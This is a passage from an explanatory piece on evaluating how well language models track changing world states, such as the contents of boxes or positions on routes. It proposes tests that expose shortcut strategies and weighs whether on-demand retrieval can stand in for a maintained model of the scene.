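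### Tests that shortcuts can't pass

Kim and Schuster set out four conditions for a fair test of tracking. The right answer should not match what usually happens in text, as it would if eggs always ended up in a bowl. No single word should give the answer away, as "drain" does. The examples used to teach the task should share few words with the test, and a model should not be able to pass by filling new words into a familiar template.

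The mechanisms in earlier sections suggest further conditions. Each of the following cases targets a shortcut that would work on simpler texts.

| What to include | What to ask | Shortcut it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Identical objects | Two boxes each hold a pill, and someone removes one. Is the other still there? | Marking a word as removed instead of a particular object |
| Reversed changes | Someone removes a peach and puts it back, or swaps two boxes twice. Where is everything now? | Treating every removal as final, or applying only the last swap |
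| Middle positions | What does the tenth of 20 people love? | Finding facts only by rough order of mention |
| Things the text has stopped discussing | What is in each of the other boxes? | Collecting only the facts that the expected question requires |

One variant of Kim and Schuster's task already comes close to the identical-object test. Its texts include both a big brain and a small brain, but an instruction may say just "the brain" if the box holds only one. Identifying which brain moved therefore requires tracking what was in the box at that point. GPT-3.5 had some success, but its accuracy approached the baseline for guessing as the changes accumulated.

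For things the text has stopped discussing, evaluators should ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the model can't use one answer to produce the next. They can then check whether the answers are consistent, for instance, that they don't put the same object in two boxes.

Evaluators can report accuracy separately for boxes whose contents have changed, as Kim and Schuster did, and can also count how often a model gets all seven boxes right. On the second measure, a model that only repeats the original contents fails whenever any box has changed.

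Evaluators can also apply Vafa and colleagues' method by describing two different series of changes that end in the same scene and checking whether the model gives the same answers. None of these checks requires access to the model's internals. *Tracking World States with Language Models* takes a similar approach to chess, comparing the legal moves in the model's predicted position with those in the actual one.

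### Reliable answers without a standing model

One could object that these tests are too strict, because a system doesn't need to maintain a model of the scene if it can retrieve the right sentences and combine them correctly whenever someone asks. Models with about 70 billion parameters scored near 100% on Drożdż and Heilbron's stories, and whether they had updated anything as they read would make little difference to a user.

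Vafa and colleagues' results partly support this objection. The random-walk model treated two routes to the same state alike only half the time, yet it completed 97% of its routes when a random detour replaced half of its turns. Their definition of a correct world model requires only that a model accept exactly the sequences that are possible in the world, which a system could do without a stored map by working everything out from scratch. Consistency and upkeep are therefore separate parts of having one current state, and a system might have consistency without upkeep.

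But good answers to familiar questions don't show that a model is consistent. The model trained on shortest routes completed 99% of routes without detours, but only 69% when random detours at 1% of turns took it off its usual paths. A model that works out each answer separately may likewise be reliable only for the kinds of questions it has learned to handle.

A standing model of the scene would also be useful when nobody asks a question. Li and colleagues give the example of a player who takes the key from a chest that contained nothing else. The text shouldn't then describe the player taking an apple from the chest. A reader with an up-to-date picture would notice the contradiction immediately, without being asked about the chest. Researchers could test whether a model assigns such a sentence a lower probability than one that fits the scene, and whether it points out the problem unprompted.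 Passing these tests wouldn't prove that the model had kept its record of the chest up to date, though, because the word "chest" in the new sentence could trigger retrieval of the earlier events, just as a question would.
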